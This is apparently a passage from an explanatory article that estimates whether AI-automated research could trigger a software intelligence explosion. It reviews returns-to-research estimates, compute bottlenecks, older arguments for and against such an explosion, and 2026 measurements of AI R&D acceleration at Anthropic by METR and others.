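| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of the yes/no kind | 3.5 |

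Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which has the best data, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out changes in their ability and equipment. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computing graduates. They advise treating this estimate especially cautiously.

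METR estimated the effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by having an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and it is an average over the whole contest, so it does not show whether later gains took more work. If each 1% gain took the same amount of work throughout, returns in percentage terms did not diminish.

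### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned these estimates into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that AI has replaced every researcher at an AI company and that the company's computing power then stays constant. To estimate r for this scenario, they start with the figure for image recognition and adjust it five times.

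| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measured, using researcher numbers as effort |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 | Judged, from small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after the main training, such as better prompts | 4 | Judged |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 | Judged |
| No larger hardware on which to try new methods | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
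| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 | Calculated from a guess about how far away the limits are |

The second row matters most. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the workforce would equal one doubling of training efficiency, including its effect on how capable each AI researcher is. They chose 2, which lies between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human workers. If the value were 1, the same calculation would give 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow.

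They then allow r to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 (a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2), with equal probability for equal ratios. This gives a probability of about 58% that r is above 1, hence their figure of about 60% for acceleration. That figure reflects how they chose to represent their uncertainty. If the median were 0.6 and the range still ran from a third of the median to three times the median, the same calculation would give 27%.

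The forecast also needs a starting speed and a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate from surveys and simple models that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They guess that software could then become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. That range is based partly on a comparison with people, whose learning takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, whereas training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28. The rest depends on guesses about how far human learning falls short of the most efficient learning possible.

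Simulations with these values give a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. In the median case, r falls below 1 after roughly a 70-fold improvement and progress then slows, although it may still be much faster than today. Less capable systems could make many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, which would leave less room for a sudden jump. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much confidence in its specific numbers.

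### Experiments need computing power

All the software estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly. Researchers may have found better algorithms because they could run more and larger experiments. If so, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

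How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

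The first column is another case of Amdahl's law. Experiments take half the time, so even unlimited labour can only double the pace. If σ is below 1, a software explosion on fixed hardware soon ends, whatever r was in the past. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 using data from leading AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing. Another version allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas for the largest models. In that version the two were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with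 twice as much of each.

Forethought's August report notes that researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, 900 times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at 22% of normal speed and together do about 200 times as much work. But their estimate was for a tenfold cut, and nobody has experience of a 900-fold one.

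Forethought's March report suggests several ways round the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Automated researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and test ideas on small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.

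Small experiments are less useful for discovering methods that help only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that such methods account for most of the past gain in training efficiency. The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outpaced the available computing power, so progress stops until the company buys more chips. The truth is probably less extreme, but this objection is stronger than a general appeal to diminishing returns because it identifies an input, computing power, that AI researchers cannot multiply by copying themselves.

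If each new model also needs months of training, the loop can't run faster than that, however good the researchers are. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

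### Arguments from chess, science and the brain

Several older arguments amount to claims about r or about the link between A and R. In the Princeton post that compared machine design to chess, Edward Felten suggested logarithmic growth. With λ = 1, this corresponds to an r of slightly more than 0.5, lower than any of the software estimates above. Chess is also the only field in that table with an r below 1, so it may be unrepresentative. Chess ratings are also logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

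François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, because scientists invent instruments and computers that help them do more science. Yet by his account, progress has been roughly linear while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He also argued that a brain achieves little without the tools and knowledge of the civilisation around it.

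Yudkowsky replied that same year that science has never improved the scientists' brains, so the most important part of the loop is missing. He pointed to world economic output as a self-improving system that has grown exponentially, and to humans and chimpanzees, which have similarly structured brains but very different achievements.

Chollet's history covers research that got harder while each researcher's brain stayed the same. It is therefore evidence about β but, as Yudkowsky rightly says, not about a loop in which R rises with A. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is weaker. It suggests that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but humans also had thousands of generations to accumulate knowledge, as Chollet would point out, and the comparison gives no value for r. Chollet's second argument, that a brain depends on its surroundings, still applies to the dispute over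 computing power, because experiments are one of the things a brain needs from them.

Thorstad's case has the same gap where it relies on ideas getting harder to find. The fall in research productivity for chips is one of the best-known examples of that pattern, yet r for chips is about 5. His argument that a single slow component can hold back a whole system is better, because it doesn't depend on r.

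Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, all known exact methods take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and some people infer that greater intelligence would soon stop helping. Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a system can often accept an approximate answer, or solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose. A delivery company, for instance, doesn't need the shortest possible route through a thousand addresses, and ordinary software can find one nearly as short. He adds that a small advantage can be decisive in a competition. These points defeat the claim that complexity theory rules out superhuman AI, but they do much less to show that progress would accelerate, because a system could win every contest by a small margin and still improve slowly.

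Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, rejects the starting point of both sides. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. Once a small group finds it, he expects that getting from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one will take little further research. If he is right, values of r from image recognition or language models are irrelevant, because they measure steady improvement in a different kind of system.

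The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model, so much more efficient learning is possible. That doesn't show that the method is simple or that anyone is close to finding it. The history of the transformer is mixed evidence on whether diminishing returns will stop acceleration, since this one design produced a large part of the recent gains in efficiency, but only together with a huge increase in computing.

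### Measuring the loop in 2026

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the quality of software. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much better software raises a model's capabilities, and how much greater capabilities raise research effort. If the product of the three exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing.

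Training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1, which implies that doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in one score. The feedback loop between better AI and faster research therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points on the index at least double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

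There is almost no direct evidence on the third quantity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

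This conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. Another listed estimate has overall efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it would cut the threshold to about 7%, and the same 9% would then be enough. The threshold could also be higher, if total research effort has grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

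A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, then another of 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. As long as staff and computing keep growing, such a loop could eventually more than double the pace of progress without becoming explosive.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could end. If AI can improve only one of two stages of training, progress stalls under Amdahl's law until AI can improve the other too. Some parts, such as code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, have little room for improvement. And AI might improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training code faster, but slowly at everything else.

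### Anthropic's reported doubling

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for stricter security and monitoring, reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Claude models.

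The two claims are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. In practice, AI takes time to do the work it leads and also helps with work that people lead, so the share it leads can overstate or understate the speed-up.

At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The table also gives figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

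| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement | About 2 times the earlier pace (range 1.3 to 3) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |
| Speed-up given when Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Staff's productivity with the newest internal model | Up to 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
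| Agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours, March to October | 23% to 46% | OpenAI, self-reported |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very uncertain about this. It gives the staff polls almost no weight, because people answered them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

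Outsiders can't check the most important step. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. METR also warns that its index covers easily verified tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the speed-up look larger than it is.

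METR partly disagrees with Anthropic's August judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubling of overall progress understates what AI has done, because AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. The growth model supports this. If software and computing each produced half of earlier progress, and computing still contributes as much as before, progress from software has to triple for the total to double. With λ at 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use for labour when computing is fixed, that takes 39 times as much research labour. With λ at 0.5, it takes nine times as much. The 39-fold increase is well above even the staff's own estimates,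 so either extra labour helps more than Davidson and Houlden assume, or METR's index overstates the gain.

Naam was more sceptical in September 2026. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The company's later figures, in the last row of the table, show success doubling between March and October. But more success on separate tasks does not necessarily make research faster, and OpenAI says people remain central to its work.

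The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where he says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

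A doubling of the pace cannot show whether r is above 1. When a company first gives its researchers much better tools, research effort jumps and progress speeds up whatever the value of r. Once staff, computing and the use of AI stop growing, the pace should keep rising if the loop is strong enough to sustain itself (r above 1), and settle or fall back if it is not. At Anthropic all three were still growing in October 2026, so its record is consistent with either case.
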